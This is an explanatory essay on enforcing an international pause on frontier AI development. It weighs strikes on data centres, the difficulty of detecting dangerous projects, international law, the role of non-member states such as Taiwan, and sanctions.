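An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose a strike has a 2% chance of leading to a war that kills two billion people, or 40 million expected deaths. If the AI project it targets has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the project's expected toll is 80 million, and a government that cared only about expected deaths would strike. If the government put the project's risk at 0.25%, the expected toll would be 20 million, and the strike would be the greater danger. Two governments with different estimates could therefore each think the other reckless, and the country under attack might see only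 an attempt to destroy its leading industry.

Defenders reply that the early steps kill nobody, and that states can reduce the danger by announcing what they will attack and by building data centres far from cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both measures. They would probably lower the risk of a misunderstanding, but a government that has lost its most valuable project to a cyberattack will still be under pressure to respond.

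Detection is a second difficulty. An attacker must know where a data centre is and also that the computers inside are close to producing something intolerable. Automated AI research could run in a data centre that had served ordinary customers the week before. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A false alarm about AI would be easier to raise, since software leaves less evidence than a chemical plant. Governments could also mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service might have been slower. The new incident channel could help if both sides used it honestly.

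Even accurate sabotage may only delay an AI program. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A model's weights are much easier to replace, because engineers can keep a copy in another building. But a delay may be enough, for instance to give diplomats or safety researchers a few more months. Destroying chips would cause a longer delay than deleting files, provided inspectors were watching the factories that made replacements.

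International law mostly prohibits preventive strikes. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad that it feared would supply a nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme.

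MIRI answers that states threatened acts of self-protection long before modern treaties, and that the UN Charter provides for legal military action. Members of an agreement could also consent in advance to limited measures on their own territory. That would not help against a country that never joined, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not accepted it. The Security Council could authorise action against such a country, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States could each veto it.

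### Countries outside the agreement

Most countries could not build a frontier model today, but an agreement between two governments would still depend on several others, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands because of their role in chip production. China claims Taiwan and would not sign a treaty with it as a state, but Taiwan could take part in other ways. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States.

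Other governments would mainly want to know what they would get in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer members chips for permitted uses, access to the best existing models and a share of medical advances. Smaller states might also demand a vote, which the MIRI draft does not initially give them. Without one, they would be accepting a permanent limit set by the two countries with the most to gain from keeping their lead.

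According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If China joined a halt, it could press these partners to join too. If it did not, Chinese companies might be able to train models or rent computing power in those countries, out of American reach.

The draft would not require members to enforce the ban on countries that stayed out, but members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against them. The pressure on these countries would come largely from trade. They could not buy AI chips from members, and they would risk wider sanctions if they sheltered a banned project.

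Sanctions would usually be enough to deter a government motivated by money from hosting a banned laboratory. Suppose a country with an annual output of $500 billion earned $5 billion a year from hosting one. If sanctions cut its output by 3%, it would lose $15 billion, three times what it gained. A loss that large would depend on the United States, China and Europe all taking part, because a country that loses one large customer can often sell to another.

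The same sum would not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it safe from all its enemies. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions that left its people much poorer. But North Korea could mine its own uranium, whereas a country that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would need tens of thousands of chips from factories it did not control.
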